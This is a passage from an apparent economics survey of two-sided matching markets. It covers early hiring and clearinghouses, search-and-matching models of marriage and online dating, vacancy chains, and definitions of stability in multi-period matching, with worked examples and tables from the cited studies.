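Both rules almost stopped early matching among the lows, who had mainly worried about ending up with nobody. The highs also had to worry about getting a low partner, which happened to 14 per cent of them under the Newcastle rule and 3 per cent under deferred acceptance. A low partner meant a loss of about $10, so it was well worth paying a dollar or two to match early and avoid one.

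High-productivity firms and workers did not trust either clearinghouse at first. They kept trying to match early, and those who failed had to use the clearinghouse. When it used deferred acceptance, they usually got a good partner, and from the 20th market onwards high-productivity workers refused every first-period offer. Firms were slower to stop making these offers. Kagel and Roth suggest that organisers, who usually concentrate on persuading employers, should pay more attention to applicants.

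In other sessions, Kagel and Roth cut the value of a match between two highs by $5, so a high who got a low partner lost about $5 instead of $10. Early matching among the highs then fell by about half as soon as either clearinghouse opened, with no significant change afterwards. The choice of rule mattered much less with this smaller loss.

All twelve participants were present from the start, and each knew what every possible partner was worth. The experiment therefore shows that a stable clearinghouse can stop early hiring caused by congestion. It doesn't test whether a clearinghouse would stop early hiring by people who fear newcomers or want insurance.

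### When a stable clearinghouse is not enough

The success of the residency match suggests that a stable clearinghouse is a general cure for unravelling. Niederle and Roth (2003) report only three failures in around a hundred markets. A stable clearinghouse removes two reasons to hurry. Employers no longer run out of time to make offers, and no employer and applicant who wait and report their preferences honestly can end up both wishing they had matched with each other.

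A stable clearinghouse can't tell people today who will arrive tomorrow. In Du and Livne's model, the second period already works like a perfect stable clearinghouse, yet people still have reasons to avoid it. A clearinghouse also doesn't insure people against turning out to be less productive than they had hoped. Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1999 that, even without uncertainty, some sets of preferences make early contracts inevitable when employers have several posts.

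Gastroenterology shows how a working clearinghouse can collapse. The profession had decided to train fewer specialists and extend their training by a year. In 1996 the number of applicants fell even faster than the number of posts.

| Year | Posts in the match | Share filled | Applicants per post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 337 | 89% | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 298 | 75% | 0.9 |
| 1997 | 213 | 85% | 1.1 |
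| 1998 | 99 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 14 | – | – |

The shortage of applicants lasted only one year, but programmes kept leaving the match. Once many of them hired early, those that waited had fewer good candidates to choose from.

An early match needs an employer who wants to make an offer and an applicant who wants to accept it, so a shortage alone isn't enough to cause this. Niederle and Roth tested this in a laboratory with C. Nicholas McKinney. When applicants were plentiful, they were eager to accept early offers, but employers had little reason to make any. When everyone knew that applicants were scarce, employers made early offers, but applicants preferred to wait. The match broke down when only employers could see the shortage. This probably happened in 1996, when programmes noticed how few applications had come in while applicants still thought that posts were scarce. In *Unraveling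 Results from Comparable Demand and Supply*, Niederle, Roth and Ünver (2010) similarly conclude that, in markets where workers' quality becomes known late, inefficient early matching occurs in equilibrium only if the two sides are comparable in number.

The American Gastroenterology Association announced in 2005 that it would bring back the match in 2006. Niederle and Roth (2007) report in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring Practices* that reopening the clearinghouse was not enough, because employers also needed policies that made it safe to delay hiring. An employer that waits while others hire early risks losing its best candidates for good. If applicants could withdraw from early acceptances, that risk would be smaller and employers would gain less by rushing them.

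## Online dating and search with a steady inflow

In the markets for young doctors and judges' clerks, jobs start on a set date, but the search for a spouse has no such date. Single people meet one at a time, each pair decides whether to stay together, and newcomers keep arriving. Economists study such markets with search models, which have provided the main defence of the static theory. According to this defence, if meeting people is easy enough, searchers will end up in a stable matching even though nobody sees the whole market.

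### The value of searching

Suppose a single woman meets α men a year on average, at random times. Marrying a man is worth u to her, where u varies from man to man, and being single is worth nothing. She discounts the future at a rate of r a year. Let V be her value of waiting.

When she meets a man, her gain G is u − V if he is willing to marry her and she prefers him to waiting. Otherwise G is zero, and she goes on searching. In a short time h she meets somebody with probability αh, so

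V = (V + αh · E[G]) / (1 + rh),

where E[G] is her average gain from a meeting. Multiplying both sides by 1 + rh and cancelling V leaves

rV = α · E[G].

The left side is what she loses by waiting a year, and the right side is what she can expect to gain from a year's meetings. The left side rises with V and the right side falls, so only one value of V satisfies the equation. Her best rule is to accept any man worth more than V and refuse the rest.

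In Doval's market, what Erdős could get by waiting depended on whether Shapley left with Kuhn. Here the market is so large that no single departure changes anyone's prospects, so the value of waiting, V, is a single number and nobody has to guess what particular people will do. V still depends on how choosy everyone else is, because a woman's prospects depend on which men would accept her, and that depends on the men's own values of waiting. In equilibrium, each person's threshold is the best reply to everyone else's.

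### Classes instead of ranks

*Marriage and Class* (Burdett and Coles, 1997) studied this equilibrium, and their 1999 survey, *Long-Term Partnership Formation*, explains it with simpler examples. The most striking result concerns markets where everyone agrees on who is attractive. If such a market is one-shot, the only stable matching pairs men and women of equal rank.

Suppose single men and women have qualities from 1 to 10, all equally common, and marrying someone is worth their quality. Everyone meets one person a year and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Since α/r is 10 and each quality makes up a tenth of the singles, V equals the sum of a person's gains over the ten qualities.

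The best woman can have any man. If she accepts men of quality 7 or more, then

V = (10 − V) + (9 − V) + (8 − V) + (7 − V),

which gives V = 6.8. She is right to accept a 7 and refuse a 6. The best man reasons in the same way, so he accepts any woman of quality 7 or more, and so do all the other men, who are no choosier than he is. A woman of quality 7 therefore has exactly the same choice of men as a woman of quality 10, and sets the same threshold. People of quality 7 to 10 form a class and marry only each other. Those of quality 6 are the best of the rest, and the same calculation gives the next class.

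| Class | Value of waiting | Average quality of spouse | Average search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 10 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 2.5 years |
| 4 to 6 | 3.75 | 5 | 3.3 years |
| 2 to 3 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 years |

A man of quality 10 may marry a woman of quality 7, while a woman of quality 10 marries a man of quality 7. The two 10s are a blocking pair, but they didn't meet while both were single. A small difference in someone's own quality can also make a large difference in the quality of the spouse they expect, which is 8.5 for someone of quality 7 but only 5 for someone of quality 6.

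If people meet ten others a year instead of one, the classes disappear. For a person of quality n who holds out for a spouse of the same quality, waiting is worth 10n/11, which is more than n − 1 for every quality up to 10. Everyone therefore refuses anyone of lower quality, and the market pairs people rank by rank, as the static theory predicts. Burdett and Coles report that, in general, faster meetings produce more and smaller classes, so that matching approaches exact pairing.

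The classes depend on people caring only about their spouse's quality. If attractive people also gain more from marrying any given partner, they lose more by waiting and may accept partners whom less attractive people would refuse.

### Who replaces the people who leave

In the example, people in the top class marry four times as fast as people of quality 1. For all ten qualities to stay equally common, two newcomers exactly like each couple who marry must immediately replace them. Burdett and Coles call these newcomers "clones" and concede that this replacement assumption is probably the least reasonable of the usual ones, though the easiest to work with.

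Fixing the inflow and letting the mix of singles adjust is more natural. The same inflow can then support two different outcomes. Suppose people are either attractive or plain, and everyone values attractive people at 7 and plain people at 5. A fifth of newcomers are attractive. As before, everyone meets one person a year and discounts at 10 per cent.

| | Everyone marries the first person they meet | Each type marries only its own |
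| --- | --- | --- |
| Attractive share of singles | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Value to an attractive person of holding out for another | 4.67 | 5.38 |
| Would he or she accept a plain person, worth 5? | Yes | No |

If attractive people accept anybody, both types leave at the same rate and attractive people remain a fifth of the singles, so they are too rare to be worth holding out for. If attractive people marry only each other, they take longer to find a spouse and build up to a third of the singles, which makes holding out worthwhile. Burdett and Coles call this a sorting externality. Each outcome sustains itself, although the static theory allows only the second.

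The first outcome disappears once people meet more than 1.25 others a year, because attractive people then do better by holding out even when they are a fifth of the singles. Like the classes, it results from slow meetings, so it is consistent with the claim that the static theory is right when search takes little time.

### Why cheap search should lead to stability

Adachi (2003), in *A search model of two-sided matching under nontransferable utility*, proved a version of this claim for any preferences, even when people rank potential partners differently. As search costs fall to zero, the set of equilibrium outcomes becomes the set of stable matchings. As in the static theory, the two sides' interests conflict, because one sex loses when the other becomes choosier.

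The equation for the value of waiting shows why. Dividing it by α gives

(r/α) · V = E[G].

As meetings become faster or people become more patient, r/α falls to zero, and the average gain from a meeting must fall to zero too. Because clones replace the people who leave, each type keeps a fixed share of the pool, so the average gain can vanish only if no willing partner is worth more than V. In the limit, everyone gets the best partner who would accept them, so there are no blocking pairs.

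The proof depends on the clones. Without them, popular types also marry sooner when meetings are faster, so fewer of them are single at any time. A woman might meet ten times as many men a year and still meet her favourite type no more often than before.

### When fast meetings are not enough

Lauermann and Nöldeke (2014), in *Stable Marriages and Search Frictions*, dropped the assumption that clones replace people who marry. In their model, newcomers of each type arrive at a constant rate, and the pool of singles depends on who has been marrying whom. Nobody discounts the future, but everyone still searching faces a constant risk of being forced to give up and stay single. They then let meetings become more and more frequent.

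They proved that the outcome is certain to approach a stable matching only if the market has exactly one. Each stable matching is still the limit of some equilibrium, but if there are several, other equilibria approach unstable outcomes that waste possible marriages.

Their example uses the same preferences as the four-agent market that illustrated the classic theorems, which has two stable matchings. Suppose a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ now stand for four types of people, with many of each, and that matching with a first choice is worth 2 and with a second choice 1. In the troublesome equilibrium, everyone has the following prospects.

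| Result of searching | Chance | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 1/3 | 2 |
| Second choice | 1/3 | 1 |
| Single for good | 1/3 | 0 |

The value of waiting is therefore 1, the same as the value of a second choice. People always accept their first choice, but they are indifferent about accepting their second, and do so only some of the time. In every meeting, one person is keen and the other is indifferent. If meetings become twice as frequent, people are half as likely to accept their second choice at each meeting, and the three chances stay the same. However fast people meet, a third stay single, although they all find one another acceptable. If they tossed a coin between the two stable matchings instead, everyone's expected value would be 1.5.

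This can't happen when there is only one stable matching. Lauermann and Nöldeke show how to construct two different stable matchings from the pairs that form in any such outcome. When there are several stable matchings, each side can hold out for the one it prefers, and both can lose by doing so.

How seriously to take these equilibria depends on how people behave when they are indifferent. Adachi assumed that an indifferent person always accepts. Lauermann and Nöldeke find that under this rule Adachi's conclusion holds even without clones, and that it is enough for indifferent people to accept anyone who is keen on them. Lauermann and Nöldeke still think it natural to let indifferent people refuse sometimes, because otherwise some markets with slower meetings have no equilibrium. Also, where payments aren't possible, a keen partner can't pay an indifferent person to accept.

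The unstable outcomes look fragile, because they depend on a large population keeping one another exactly indifferent. They also affect only people who have different partners in different stable matchings, and such people are few when one side of the market is larger than the other or when people broadly agree about who is attractive. In the Los Angeles laboratory, participants usually reached a stable matching even when there were several. The defence is weaker where it relies on a limit theorem, which doesn't establish how small search frictions have to be or whether any real market comes close.

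### Online daters in San Diego and Boston

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, tested the static theory on a market where search takes very little effort. They had records of everything that 3,004 men and 2,783 women in two cities did on a dating site over three and a half months in 2003. Users could browse profiles freely, and paying members could write to as many people as they liked. The sample excluded users who wanted only a casual relationship.

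Hitsch and colleagues estimated preferences from first emails. If a man looks at two profiles and writes to only one of the women, he presumably prefers her. In the search model, only the woman he writes to is worth more to him than waiting. The statistical model scores each profile by the person's traits, how far they differ from the user's own, and a random component for tastes the data don't capture. It also gives each user a separate threshold for writing to someone. Hitsch and colleagues measured looks by having 100 students at the University of Chicago rate the photographs.

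Hitsch and colleagues found little sign that users avoided writing to people they thought were out of reach, which would have made users' emails reflect their expectations as well as their tastes. Users at every level of attractiveness were more likely to write to people with better photographs, and allowing for the chance of a reply barely changed the estimates. Rejection was common, with 71 per cent of men's first emails and 56 per cent of women's getting no answer.

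Hitsch and colleagues ran deferred acceptance with these preferences 100 times, drawing new random components each time. They compared the predicted couples with pairs who had exchanged contact details or written something like "let's meet". The table shows the correlation between partners' traits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Trait | Actual online matches | Predicted stable matches |
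| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Body mass index | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The predictions are fairly close except on looks, where many users had posted no photograph. They are also a real test, because the preferences came from first emails, and only about 4 per cent of men's and 6 per cent of women's led to a match. Whether the men or the women proposed made almost no difference.

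The test is still weak because many different sets of couples could produce the same correlations. Online matches are also not final, since a user could exchange phone numbers with several people, whereas each person in a stable matching has at most one partner.

Hitsch and colleagues also asked whether the site's users would have done better under deferred acceptance, and concluded that they would have gained little or nothing. Their estimates did show a gain of about 64 places in a man's ranking of the women and 57 places in a woman's ranking of the men. But the researchers can't see the private tastes that brought a real couple together, so their method makes every real match look worse than it was. When they applied the method to simulated couples who were already in a stable matching, it showed an even larger gain, of about 115 places.

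The estimates also suggest that online daters, unlike the people in the example with classes, are far from agreeing on a ranking. When Hitsch and colleagues removed the preference for similar partners and predicted the couples again, this time for a population like that of the two cities, the correlation between partners fell to 0.09 for age and 0.06 for education. Because tastes differ so much, people compete less for the same partners, and the average user's stable partner was close to his or her first choice.

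### The education gap in marriages

Search is slower offline and depends more on where people spend their time. Hitsch and colleagues reweighted their users to resemble the population of the two cities and used the same preferences to predict who would marry whom. The figures for age, education and income in actual marriages come from the 2000 census, and those for height and looks come from earlier, smaller studies.

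| Trait | Actual marriages | Predicted | Predicted without the random component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Education | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Income | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Height | 0.31 to 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Looks | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

The model underpredicts similarity between spouses most in education, where husbands and wives are much more alike than in a stable matching. It also predicts too few marriages within ethnic groups. In the census data, 72 per cent of married black men had a black wife, but the model predicted 43 per cent.

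Search offers an obvious explanation for why couples tend to have similar education. People meet many of their potential partners at school and at work, where most others have a similar education. In one American survey, 60 per cent of married couples had met at school, at work, at a private party, in church, or at a gym or social club. In a national survey of women aged 15 to 44, the correlation in education was 0.56 among couples who were only dating, about the same as among married couples. The similarity therefore seems to arise when people meet or start dating, rather than when they decide to marry.

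The last column of the table suggests a different explanation: the random component may represent careless clicks that people correct before they marry, rather than real tastes. Without it, the predicted correlation in education rises to 0.53, and most of the gap disappears. Preferences therefore leave between about 12 and 68 per cent of educational sorting unexplained, depending on how one interprets the random component. But without that component, the model also predicts far too much sorting by income, and the number of couples falls from about 3,240 to about 430, with every Asian man left single.

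Hitsch and colleagues also mention that daters on the site may have different tastes from other people, and that spouses can compensate each other in ways that the static theory rules out. They can't separate these explanations with their data.

### Finding out who likes you

An experiment on a more recent dating platform suggests that obstacles to search remain even when browsing takes almost no effort. Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, studied users of an app that showed one random profile at a time. Users could "like" the person or write to them, but normally had to click "like" before learning whether the other person had liked them. The researchers told a random group of users in advance whether each person had liked them.

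Among users who matched with someone who had liked them, couples in the informed group differed more in age, education, body type, race and popularity than couples in the control group. Most first messages get no reply, so users think about their chances before writing. Without better information, they guess that someone similar to themselves is more likely to answer. Informed users could see when someone quite different had liked them, and they wrote to that person.

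Yoo and colleagues then estimated a model of how users search and used it to predict a stable matching without obstacles. They attribute the following shares of the similarity between partners to obstacles rather than preferences.

| Trait | Share of sorting due to obstacles |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 9% |
| Years of schooling | 12% |
| Race | 21% |
| Popularity | 40% |

Removing every obstacle would also improve the average man's partner by 9.9 per cent of the length of his ranking, and the average woman's by 3.5 per cent. Revealing who had liked whom would achieve only a small part of this, less than 1 per cent for either sex.

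These results conflict with the finding that the site in San Diego and Boston worked about as well as deferred acceptance. The platforms differed, and so did the definition of a match, which in the newer study means that two people exchanged at least four messages. But the main disagreement is about how reluctant people are to approach someone. Hitsch and colleagues estimated that the effort of writing and the prospect of rejection hardly deterred people. Yoo and colleagues think the prospect of rejection, or of having to reject someone else, discourages people even from clicking a button.

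The experiment is the stronger evidence on this point because it changed only what users knew. It shows that not knowing who would accept you can affect who pairs with whom. The percentages are less certain because no user experienced a market without obstacles, so the figures depend on the model. Even so, preferences account for most of the sorting in the model, as Hitsch and colleagues also concluded.

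In Adachi's model, search frictions are small when people meet quickly or don't mind waiting. Each meeting also immediately reveals whether both people are willing to match. A dating app can show a user hundreds of profiles an hour without revealing whether interest is mutual, so its users may be further from a stable matching than one would expect from how fast they browse.

### How many people one needs to meet

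A searcher who stops early has met only a few possible partners. Aguiar and Hong calculate how many people stay single if the market is stable only among pairs who have come across each other. They assume a large market with equal numbers on both sides, random preferences and random meetings, and count only meetings between people who find each other acceptable. To leave no more than a share ε of people single, a stable matching requires an average of

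[ln(1/ε)]² / (1 − ε)

such meetings per person. To match 99 per cent of people, each needs to meet about 21 acceptable partners. If an organiser could ignore blocking pairs and simply match as many people as possible, about 5 would do.

Aguiar and Hong then used data from 21 speed-dating events. Nearly everyone on one side had met and rated everyone on the other, so they could hide some meetings and work out what would have happened if those meetings hadn't taken place. They treated every date as acceptable and gave each person on the proposing side an average of 3.65 meetings. The percentages refer to the side with fewer people.

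| Which meetings took place | How the organiser matched people | Share matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Stable matching | 85.9% |
| Random | As many pairs as possible | 95.3% |
| Those that deferred acceptance would need | Stable matching | 100% |

These calculations cover possible matchings and don't show who went on to form a couple. They also assume that people would have given the same ratings if they had met fewer others or in a different order. The data only partly support that assumption. Daters were about as likely to say yes at the end of an event as at the beginning, but their ratings fell slightly.

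The choice of whom to meet mattered as much as the matching rule. A dating site can't arrange the meetings that deferred acceptance would need unless it knows whom its users will like before they meet. If meetings are random, as most search models assume, users must meet many more people to do as well.

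## Job markets in which matches can be revised

In Doval's market, Erdős can't leave Rényi for Tucker, but most people can leave their jobs. Americans born between 1957 and 1964 held an average of 11.3 jobs between the ages of 18 and 46, according to official figures that Kadam and Kotowski cite. When people can leave, some of the static theory's predictions should hold again.

### A retirement and the moves that follow

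First jobs tend to come up all at once, when students graduate, while senior jobs come up one at a time, when somebody retires or an employer creates a post. Whoever takes a senior job often leaves another one empty, and sociologists call the resulting series of moves a vacancy chain. *Vacancy Chains and Equilibration in Senior-Level Labor Markets* (Blum, Roth and Rothblum, 1997) uses stable matching to work out where such chains end.

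Gale and Shapley's example with three people on each side and three stable matchings can be extended to illustrate a short chain. The extended example also has an employer b₄, its long-serving worker a₄, and an unemployed worker a₅.

| Worker | Ranking | Employer | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | b₁, b₂, b₄, b₃ | b₁ | a₂, a₃, a₁ |
| a₂ | b₂, b₃, b₁ | b₂ | a₃, a₁, a₂ |
| a₃ | b₃, b₁, b₂ | b₃ | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
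| a₄ | b₄ | b₄ | a₄, a₁, a₅ |
| a₅ | b₄ | | |

Suppose the market is in its employer-best matching. Every employer has its first-choice worker, while a₁, a₂ and a₃ are in their last-choice jobs, at b₃, b₁ and b₂. Then a₄ retires. An employer with a vacancy offers the job to the worker it ranks highest among those who haven't yet turned it down or left it, and a worker moves whenever she prefers an offer to her present job.

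| Vacancy at | Filled by | Who comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b₄ | a₁ | b₃ |
| b₃ | a₂ | b₁ |
| b₁ | a₃ | b₂ |
| b₂ | a₁ | b₄ |
| b₄ | a₅ | Unemployment |

Because one worker retired, every remaining worker has a better job and every employer has a worse worker. The new matching is stable, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ now have their second choices.

If those three had already been in their second-choice or first-choice jobs, a₁ would have refused b₄, which would have hired a₅ at once, and nobody else would have moved. The starting point therefore affects both the length of the chain and where it ends. A market that starts with workers in their first-choice jobs stays there, while one that starts with employers matched to their first-choice workers ends halfway between the two.

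### Why the order of offers doesn't matter

After a retirement, every blocking pair must include an employer with a vacancy. An employer that still has its worker was in no blocking pair before, and the retirement doesn't make other workers more willing to join it. Blum and colleagues call such a matching firm-quasi-stable. Workers only move to better jobs during the resulting chain of moves, so the chain must end, and no blocking pair remains when it does.

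The final matching doesn't depend on which employer acts first, because the vacancy chain can be treated as part of a run of deferred acceptance, where the order of proposals doesn't affect the outcome. In this run, employers propose, each employer with a worker ranks her first, and each employed worker refuses anything worse than her present job. The employers with workers begin by asking them to stay, the workers agree, and the rest of the run is exactly the vacancy chain.

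Blum and colleagues also show that each worker ends up with the better of her old job and the job she would get in the employer-best matching of the market after the change. No remaining worker is worse off than before, and none of the original employers is better off. A new employer gets the best worker it could have in any stable matching.

A market's history also narrows the set of stable matchings it can reach. A market that starts in its employer-best matching, and sees only retirements and new posts, will be in its employer-best matching after every chain. The result is the same whether employers fill each vacancy immediately or let several build up and fill them together. When matches are final, the date of a match can affect the outcome, as Erdős found.

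These results cover changes that make workers scarcer. When workers arrive or posts close, the roles reverse. Workers without jobs apply to employers, who may drop their current workers, and employers never end up worse off. Roth and Vande Vate proved that if both kinds of change happen at once, some sequence of blocking pairs still leads to a stable matching, but the formula no longer applies.

### Taking a bad job to get a good one

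The formula assumes that workers are honest about which jobs they prefer. But a worker can sometimes gain by refusing acceptable jobs in a one-shot market, and she may gain by accepting unacceptable ones in a vacancy chain.

Suppose the four-agent market is in its employer-best matching, so a₁ works for b₂ but prefers b₁, and a₂ works for b₁ but prefers b₂. A new employer offers a₁ a job that she likes less than her current one. Nothing changes if she refuses, but if she accepts, b₂ offers its vacancy to a₂, who leaves b₁, and b₁ then offers its vacancy to a₁. Both women now have their first choice. Accepting is risky, though, because if b₂ had hired someone unemployed instead, a₁ would have been stuck in the job she didn't want.

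### How long real chains are

White, whose work on Protestant pastors began this research, found that chains were longer when they started at a large church. Large churches often hire pastors from other large or medium-sized churches, while small churches often promote an assistant, which ends the chain. The market for American college football coaches looks similar. In the wider American labour market, Murray finds that retirements from better-paying firms lead to longer chains. About a million Americans retire each quarter, while five to eight million move directly from one employer to another.

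The chain in the worked example was shorter when workers started in better jobs, but this isn't always so. Although contented workers refuse more offers, Ando and Kitahara (2026) show in *Vacancy chain length in a matching model* that when employers can't dismiss anyone, a retirement can set off a longer chain in one matching than in another even if every worker is at least as well off in the first. They prove that the pattern in the example does hold if, in addition, no employer ranks an outsider above any of the workers it gains in the better matching.

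### The cost of becoming stable again

Chains like these restore stability, but they require many moves. Boehmer, Heeger and Niedermeier (2021), in *Theory of and Experiments on Minimally Invasive Stability Preservation*, measured how much matchings must change to restore stability in simulated markets. After changing some agents or their rankings, they looked for the new stable matching that kept as many of the old pairs as possible. Even this matching often differed greatly from the old one after only a handful of random changes.

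An organiser can avoid much of the reassignment by accepting a few blocking pairs. This matters for school systems such as New York's, where about a tenth of pupils typically drop out after the first round of places. However, this compromise is harder to compute. With strict rankings, a computer can quickly find the stable matching closest to the existing one, but finding the closest matching with a limited number of blocking pairs is NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast.

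Boehmer and colleagues also found that if deferred acceptance produced the old matching, rerunning it changes the matching almost as little as possible. For retirements and new posts, this fits the result about vacancy chains, because a chain that starts from the employer-best matching produces the same matching as a fresh run.

The chain also needs time to finish. In the worked example, a₁ takes the job at b₄ and leaves when b₂ has a vacancy. If every move bound the worker for a year, a₁, a₂ and a₃ would all have to stay in their new jobs. Then b₂ would have no worker, although it and a₁ would both prefer to be matched with each other. Blum and colleagues regard this as the main limit of their model. Employers have a reason to demand immediate answers, and if they can enforce them, the market behaves more like those where matches are final.

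### When nobody announces a departure

A vacancy chain starts because an employer knows it has a vacancy and makes offers. In *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching*, employers only answer applications, and nobody is told when someone arrives or leaves. Suppose workers a₁ and a₂ both prefer employer b₁ to employer b₂, while b₁ prefers a₁ and b₂ prefers a₂. In the stable matching, a₁ works for b₁ and a₂ works for b₂. If a₁ leaves, a₂ could have the job she prefers, but b₂ keeps accepting her, so she sees no change. She can find out only by applying to b₁, and if a₁ is still there, she loses a round's work.

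The paper's solution is for workers to rerun deferred acceptance from time to time and to keep the resulting jobs for longer and longer stretches in between. If the stretches double, a million rounds contain only about 20 reruns. The number of rounds in which the matching is wrong is then at most of the order of

t* + K² log T,

where t* is the date of the last arrival or departure, K the number of employers and T the total number of rounds. No method that recovers as quickly can beat this by more than a factor of about K².

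The same approach works when both sides discover what they like only by working together. The second term then becomes K⁴ log T / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in value that they need to detect. Halving the gap between two jobs roughly quadruples the time it takes to tell which is better.

The guarantee is useful only if people eventually stop entering and leaving the market. Otherwise, t* stays close to T, and the formula allows the matching to be wrong nearly all the time.

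### Hospitals that hire every year

In all these models, people respond to the jobs on offer now. In the repeated market that Liu studies, hospitals hire new students every year and can also reward and punish one another for past actions.

A matching process is a rule for who should match with whom each year, given the history so far. It is self-enforcing if two conditions hold after every possible history.

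- No student would rather be unemployed than take the job the process gives her.
- No hospital can gain, counting all later years, by departing from the process with students who each prefer it to their assigned job.

It is enough to check that a hospital can't gain by departing once and then returning to the process. If hospitals care only about the current year, the definition reduces to ordinary stability.

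In Liu's example, two urban hospitals, b₁ and b₂, and a rural one, b₃, each have two posts. Five students with the same preferences arrive every year. Each hospital values a pair of students at the sum of their separate values.

| Student | Value to b₁ | Value to b₂ | Value to b₃ | Student's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 5 | 2 | 2 | b₂, b₁, b₃ |
| a₂ | 4 | 4 | 5 | b₂, b₁, b₃ |
| a₃ | 3 | 5 | 3 | b₁, b₂, b₃ |
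| a₄ | 2 | 3 | 4 | b₁, b₂, b₃ |
| a₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | b₁, b₂, b₃ |

The rural hospital gets only a₅ in both stable matchings, as the static theorem requires. The hospitals can do something else.

| Matching | b₁ hires | b₂ hires | b₃ hires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student-best stable | a₃, a₄ (worth 5) | a₁, a₂ (6) | a₅ (1) |
| Hospital-best stable | a₁, a₃ (8) | a₂, a₄ (7) | a₅ (1) |
| Unstable | a₁, a₅ (6) | a₃, a₄ (8) | a₂ (5) |

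In the unstable matching, b₁ would gladly replace a₅ with a₂, who would gladly come. But suppose everyone understands that if a hospital ever poaches a student, the market will switch to the student-best stable matching for good. By poaching a₂, b₁ would get 9 this year and 5 in every later year, instead of 6 every year. With a discount factor of δ, it keeps to the plan if

6 > 9(1 − δ) + 5δ,

which means δ above three quarters. The other urban hospital could also get 9 once, but it has more to lose and keeps to the plan if δ is above one third. The threat is believable in the sense that the punishment is itself a stable matching, so no hospital and student would want to depart from it.

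The rural hospital now hires its favourite student every year instead of its least favourite. It still fills just one post, but with enough patience it can sometimes fill a second. If δ is above about 0.89, b₁ will accept leaving its own second post empty every other year, which lets a₅ join a₂ at the rural hospital in those years. In an early version of the work, Liu describes this as hospitals voluntarily cutting their hiring. The rural hospitals theorem therefore doesn't rule out help for rural hospitals if the other hospitals expect to meet again next year.

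Such help is impossible if the students all agree on which hospital is best. If every student instead prefers b₁ to b₂ and b₂ to b₃, then b₁ can always hire its two favourites, a₁ and a₂, whatever the others do. No threat or reward can therefore affect it. With those students gone, b₂ can always hire a₃ and a₄, and the rural hospital is left with a₅. The only self-enforcing process repeats the stable matching every year, however patient the hospitals are.

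Liu proves that in markets with several grades of hospital, the share of hospitals that nobody can influence approaches zero as the market grows. Patience makes a range of outcomes possible for the rest, so the theory is less useful for predicting which one will occur.

All three hospitals do better under the unstable plan than in the student-best matching, so after b₁ poaches a student, they would have good reason to forgive it and restart the plan instead of carrying out the punishment. If b₁ expects forgiveness, the threat of punishment won't deter it. Liu's definition considers only departures led by a single hospital, so it omits a joint decision to call off the punishment.

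### What a pair that breaks away can expect

When both sides stay in the market, the workers also have to think about later years. Suppose a₁ works for b₁ and a₂ for b₂, and the plan is to keep these pairs for two years. Each of the four gets 1 from this plan this year and 3 next year. But a₁ and b₂ would be worth 2 to each other this year and 1 next year, while a₂ and b₁ would never accept each other.

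If a₁ and b₂ match now and have only each other next year, each gets 3 in total instead of 4. If they can go back to their old partners next year, each gets 5. Whether they block the plan depends on what they can expect next year, and economists have made different assumptions about that.

| Definition | What people who break away can count on |
| --- | --- |
| Damiano and Lam, 2005 | Only one another, until the end |
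| Kurino, 2009 | Outsiders as well, but no member may have reason to desert the group |
| Kadam and Kotowski, 2018 | Each other or nobody, in every later period |
| Kotowski, 2019 | The worst outcome that would be stable from then on |

Ettore Damiano and Ricky Lam were the first to study the problem. Under their strictest definition, the recursive core, a matching is stable if no group wants to break away at any date. Some markets have no such matching, as Chen and Tian (2021) point out in *Stability and Efficiency in Dynamic Matching with Transfers*, so Damiano and Lam also proposed weaker definitions that count only credible departures.

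Morimitsu Kurino lets a group that departs from a matching keep matching with outsiders, but requires the departure to be credible. Under this definition, it is stable to repeat either the stable matching that is best for workers or the one that is best for employers every period. The static theory's prediction therefore remains one possible outcome.

Under Kadam and Kotowski's definition, a pair that breaks away must manage without the rest of the market, so a₁ and b₂ don't break away and the two-year plan is stable. A stable matching is guaranteed to exist under restrictions on preferences that allow for the cost of changing jobs and a liking for the status quo. Their earlier paper, *Time Horizons, Lattice Structures, and Welfare in Multi-Period Matching* (2015), shows that under such restrictions the dynamically stable matchings form a lattice, as stable matchings do in the static model.

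Kotowski (2019), in *A Perfectly Robust Approach to Multiperiod Matching Problems*, assumes the same kind of caution that Doval assumes for final matches. People break away only if they gain under every plausible continuation, and a continuation is not plausible if people would break away from it in turn. Here a₁ and b₂ block the plan because everyone will prefer their old partner next year, so both can be sure of getting their old partners back. The only plan left is for a₁ and b₂ to spend a year together while a₂ and b₁ stay unmatched, and then for everyone to return to the old pairs. Kadam and Kotowski's definition allows both plans. Kotowski's forecast is more convincing in this example, because a₂ and b₁ would only hurt themselves by refusing to take a₁ and b₂ back. A solution always exists, and Kotowski extends the approach to markets where people arrive and leave.

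### When one job prepares for the next

People may also want a job because of where it leads. In *Stability and Substitutability in Dynamic Matching Markets*, Bando and Kawasaki (2021) give an example with two consultants and two firms, a domestic one hiring this year and a foreign one hiring next year. Consultant a₁ wants the foreign job only if he has first trained at the domestic firm. Consultant a₂ wants to work for just one year, preferably at the foreign firm. The domestic firm prefers a₂, and the foreign firm prefers a₁.

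If everyone can sign contracts for both years now and break them freely, no matching is stable. When a₂ has the domestic job, she prefers the foreign one. Once she takes it, the domestic firm hires a₁, who then has the training to replace her abroad. Left without a job, a₂ returns to the domestic firm, which prefers her to a₁, and the cycle starts again.

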